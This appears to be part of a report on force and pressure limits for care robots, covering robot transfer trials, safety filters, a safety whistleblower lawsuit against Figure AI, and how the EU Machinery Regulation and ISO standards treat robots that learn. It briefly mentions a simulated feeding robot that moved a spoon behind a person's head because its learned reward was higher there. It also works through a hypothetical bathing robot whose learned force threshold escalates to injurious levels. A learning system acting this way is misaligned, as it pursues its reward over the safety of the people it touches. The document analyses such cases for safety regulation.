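The real AIREC robot moved a 15 kg mannequin from the bed to the chair, though some attempts failed. It replayed a recorded movement at a third of the training speed and could not react if the mannequin slipped. The robot stops automatically if its motor torques or joint errors exceed their rated limits, or if its balance point leaves a 12 cm square. These checks protect the robot and keep it from tipping over, but they don't measure the force on the mannequin. They often stopped the robot while it was lowering the mannequin into the chair, so with a real patient it might freeze while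 holding the person in mid-air.

Limits designed for collisions don't suit carrying a person. A 50 kg person weighs about 490 N, so each of two arms must support roughly 245 N, well above ISO's 160 N limit for slow contact with the forearm. But if the arms support the person over 500 cm² of skin, the average pressure is only about 1 N/cm². A carrying robot therefore needs limits on pressure across the whole contact surface and on how long that pressure lasts. It also can't withdraw when a limit is exceeded, as a bathing robot can, because it would drop the person.

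Enforcing such a pressure limit requires touch sensors over much of the robot's body, which Miller and colleagues consider essential for future versions. They also calculate that AIREC's shoulder motors are too weak to hold a 50 kg person.

### A filter around general-purpose skills

Run-time limits can be combined with general-purpose skills. Wu and colleagues place a safety filter around a library of care skills, some of them learned, and use it with different robots and homes. The filter uses control barrier functions to enforce hard constraints that the designers set in advance. For example, a robot cutting food with a knife must stay at least 10 cm from any person. A language model adds soft constraints based on the task and the user's preferences, such as not blocking the view of the television. The filter may relax these soft constraints when necessary.

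The constraints can refer to distance, region, orientation or speed, but not force. They can therefore keep a knife away from someone, but they can't limit how hard a sponge presses once the robot is allowed to touch them. In the paper's feeding example, a speed limit of 0.1 m/s is a soft constraint, although speed determines how hard a spoon hits a face. Like the soft energy cap in the previous section, it needs a hard limit above it.

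### The lawsuit against Figure AI

In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in US federal court in the Northern District of California. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his allegation that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. He also alleges that the company dismissed several of his concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly. According to the complaint, impact tests produced forces twenty times the pain threshold. Figure denies the allegations and says it fired him for poor performance.

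The suit is about the robots' strength, Figure's testing of them and Gruendel's firing, not a learned comfort reward. The allegations matter beyond the factory because Figure wants to put robots in homes. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), a December profile of chief executive Brett Adcock that also covers the lawsuit, says he is promising robots that can work for hours in unfamiliar homes.

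If the claimed figure is correct, the tests risked injury, not just discomfort, because blunt injury seems to start at roughly three times the pain threshold. In the spring model behind the ISO limits, peak force is proportional to speed, so the robot would have to move at a twentieth of its test speed to stay at the pain threshold. For instance, an arm that struck at 2 m/s would have to slow to 0.1 m/s.

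## What the law lets a learning robot change

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will soon limit what robots sold in the European Union may learn. It requires the manufacturer to set the limits of a robot's safety functions. Neither the robot nor its operators may change settings in ways that could create a hazardous situation, even during learning. The provisions on control systems and moving parts give no contact force limits in newtons, so the manufacturer has to take those from a standard or justify its own.

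The Regulation covers most powered machines with moving parts, which would normally include a commercial bathing or massage robot. It exempts machines designed specifically for research and temporary laboratory use, which probably include many of the experimental robots described so far. It also exempts household appliances that fall under EU electrical or radio equipment law, though manufacturers could dispute whether a humanoid sold for housework counts as a household appliance. If a more specific EU law covers a risk, as medical device law may, that law applies to the risk instead.

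### The start date and the 2026 amendment

The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. The EU first set the date as 14 January and later corrected it, according to a list of changes from IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company. Dealers can still sell robots that manufacturers placed on the EU market under the old Directive before 20 January 2027.

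*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026. A government paper on the Northern Ireland Assembly website confirms that the start date stayed the same. The amendment changed how the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to machines. Without this change, a robot with an AI safety component would have had to meet the detailed requirements of both laws. The European Commission must now write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

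The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply without those additions for up to 18 months. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from a French occupational-risk organisation, stresses that the existing safety requirements apply in full during that time. Those requirements already include the rule on learned settings.

### Which settings may change

Section 1.2.1 of the Regulation's Annex III sets two requirements. First, the manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. A safety function carries out a protective measure, such as stopping an arm that presses too hard, and its failure could increase a risk. Second, the control system must prevent changes to settings or rules, by the machine or an operator, if those changes could lead to hazardous situations. This requirement explicitly covers the learning phase.

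The rule allows plenty of learning. A bathing robot may learn which stroke someone likes, or that they want less force on the stomach, as long as the result can't be hazardous. But the word "could" makes the test strict, because a manufacturer has to consider every setting that learning might reach, including unlikely ones. Evidence that the average force stayed low in training would not be enough.

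Robots whose behaviour evolves by itself must meet three further requirements. They must stay within their defined task and movement space, someone must be able to correct them at all times to keep them safe, and their software-based safety systems must record data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer must be able to produce for a year. The first requirement is relevant to the simulated feeding robot that took the spoon behind the person's head. If the manufacturer had defined the movement space as the area in front of the face, the control system would have had to keep the spoon there, even if the learned reward was higher elsewhere.

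All machines must also be able to log new versions of safety software, and interventions in it, for five years. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission to postpone this duty and a related one on protection against tampering, because manufacturers had no clear standards for them. It did not ask to postpone the rule on learned settings.

### Injury, discomfort and the person in the bed

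The Regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so a learned setting doesn't break the rule in section 1.2.1 just by making a wash unpleasant. The definition leaves unclear whether a setting that causes brief pain without injury would break the rule. The ISO limits for factory robots are based on the point at which contact starts to hurt, so a manufacturer that allowed contact above those limits would at least have to explain why.

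A separate section on ergonomics requires the manufacturer to reduce discomfort to the minimum possible, but only for the operator, meaning a person who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. A massage customer who sets the pressure on a screen arguably operates the robot, but a patient who lies still while a carer runs a bathing robot probably doesn't. The duty may therefore not cover the person the robot touches most.

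The patient still has some protection, because the Regulation covers injury to anyone in a machine's danger zone. Its section on moving parts also requires manufacturers to adapt their safeguards against dangerous contact and psychological stress to the way people and machines interact. A bathing robot that frightens someone could fail to meet that requirement even if it doesn't hurt them.

### When an outside body must check

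Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves. If a safety function relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", however, they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for this work. The minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, describe its involvement as obligatory. The body can examine the design, audit the manufacturer's quality system or check each unit. If the learning system is built into a robot, the obligation covers only that system.

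The European Union's reasons, given in the Regulation's preamble, are that such systems depend on data, are opaque and act autonomously, which can make harm more likely and more severe. The preamble exempts software that can't learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions.

A neural network that engineers train before sale and then freeze falls between these descriptions. One example is the force model that Sun and colleagues' dressing robot used to reject forceful movements. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A frozen network would need a notified body if the term means behaviour that came from data, but not if it means learning after sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the term covers much more than many technologists would assume.

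The ordinary meaning of "evolving" favours the narrower reading, but a manufacturer that relies on that reading is taking a risk. The reasons in the preamble favour the broader reading, because a frozen network is just as opaque and as dependent on its training data as one that keeps learning.

Official guidance has not resolved the question. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Machinery Expert Group approved four chapters of the Commission's guide on 5 November 2026. One covers section 1.2.1, but only the parts on logging and on outside influences, including attacks. In October the editors had not agreed on the text about AI safety functions. Even the finished guide will not be legally binding.

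### Two bathing robots under these rules

No court has yet applied the Regulation to a robot that learns comfort thresholds, so what follows is an interpretation. Suppose two robots start with a threshold of 35 N on the forearm and raise it by 20 per cent whenever the person asks for a firmer wash. One has a fixed ceiling of 70 N, enforced by a separate safety controller, while the other has no limit except the threshold it learns.

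| Requests for more force | Threshold with a 70 N ceiling | Threshold without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 N | 35 N |
| 2 | 50 N | 50 N |
| 6 | 70 N | 105 N |
| 12 | 70 N | 312 N |

The first robot appears to be lawful if the manufacturer can show that 70 N is safe for everyone it is meant to wash. The risk assessment has to use 70 N because the robot can learn to apply that much force, even if it stays near 35 N for most people. If a clinician lowers the ceiling for someone with fragile or numb skin, the robot would have to prevent the patient, or its own learning, from raising it again.

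The learned threshold in this design is a comfort feature, since the separate controller carries out the safety function. If that controller doesn't learn, the robot's learning probably doesn't require a notified body. But if the controller estimates contact force with a neural network, the question about frozen networks applies again, even though the 70 N figure is fixed. A company that sells such a controller separately may also need a notified body, because the Regulation lets manufacturers assess logic units for safety functions themselves only if they follow harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements.

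The second robot is very hard to reconcile with section 1.2.1. After 12 requests, its threshold is about three times the pain limit that Behrens and colleagues proposed for slow pressing on the forearm, and roughly at the level where blunt injury may begin. The person's consent doesn't solve the problem, because the rule covers changes by operators as well as by the machine. The manufacturer must also plan for misuse that follows from predictable human behaviour, and someone with little feeling in an arm might well keep asking for more.

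If the manufacturer treats the learned threshold as only a comfort setting, the robot has no protective measure against pressing too hard, and the Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks through design and protective measures before they rely on warnings. If the threshold is a safety function, a notified body would have to assess it, and learning may not change it in a hazardous way even with that body's approval.

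The July amendment addresses a similar argument under the AI Act. Under the amendment, AI systems used solely for convenience or user assistance don't count as safety components, but systems whose failure would endanger health do. The second robot's comfort learner is therefore probably a safety component and the first robot's probably isn't, whatever the manufacturer calls them.

A better defence for the second robot would be motors too weak for its arm to press with more than a safe force, so that the hardware sets the limit. Aescape's founder makes a claim of this kind about the company's massage robot. In an EU risk assessment, the manufacturer would have to support such a claim with evidence on forces and pressures.

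A maximum pressure alone would not make every learned threshold safe. After complaints about a tight grip, a robot that carries people could learn to hold someone too loosely and drop them. Its manufacturer would also have to fix a minimum level of support.

Changing a robot after sale can also shift legal responsibility. If a care home removes the 70 N ceiling and the robot then needs new protective devices that require changes to its safety controls, the care home may legally become the manufacturer and have to reassess the robot. A private owner who makes the same change for personal use does not take on those duties.

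### Contact standards outside factories

Harmonised standards normally supply the technical detail that the Regulation leaves out. A product that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. In April 2026 the Commission was still preparing its first list of standards under the new Regulation. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers without a harmonised standard to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and the state of science. This is difficult for a care robot because the factory standard ISO 10218-2 excludes care.

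The closest equivalent is ISO 13482. Its first edition covers personal care robots, and ISO (2014) warned in its summary that no exhaustive, internationally recognized pain or injury limits existed for impacts. The second edition covers service robots more generally, in homes and at work. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue entry for the second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, still showed a final draft awaiting approval. Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300* refers to a 2026 edition, so that edition may have been published since.

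The new edition may not provide a table of contact limits either. ISO's 2024 draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, has clauses on collisions, intended contact and force control. But it has no annex on force or pressure limits, and its list of required references omits ISO/TS 15066, the source of the factory limits. The draft also drops the earlier clauses on robots that carry people and sets no requirements for transporting them. When a robot moves someone from a bed to a wheelchair, the draft's contact rules may therefore not cover the most forceful part of the job.

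A companion report from ISO (2020) describes tests for collision injury and for force control in intended and unintended contact. *ISO/TR 23482-1*, a summary from Britain's standards body, BSI, explains that manufacturers choose the tests and their parameters from their own risk assessments. Two companies could therefore test similar bathing robots against different forces.

Medical robots have their own standard, IEC 80601-2-78, first published in 2019. It covers robots that support or restore a patient's movement, such as therapy exoskeletons, and relies heavily on the manufacturer's risk management. A robot that only washes a disabled person probably falls outside it, even if that person's skin is as numb as an exoskeleton user's.

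ISO has been developing ISO 25785-1 for robots that must balance actively, but it was still a working draft in 2025. It covers industrial robots, so even the finished version would not determine what a humanoid may do in someone's home. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a release from the International Federation of Robotics, reports that companies sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025 and lists safety standards among the main obstacles to wider use.

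Balancing robots need special rules partly because they can fall when they lose power. The Machinery Regulation normally requires a machine to cut power to its motors after a stop. It allows a powered stop when operation requires one, and an emergency stop must not create additional risks. For a humanoid holding a patient, a safe stop probably means staying upright with the motors on, or lowering the patient first. The robot would have to keep controlling its grip during the stop, so the manufacturer would need contact limits for the stop too.

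ISO is also drafting *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a set of common requirements for industrial and service robots that was still a working draft in April 2026. According to its scope, people of any age or ability may use service robots. Until a standard provides limits for older skin, reduced sensation and pressure that lasts for minutes, each manufacturer will have to justify its own.
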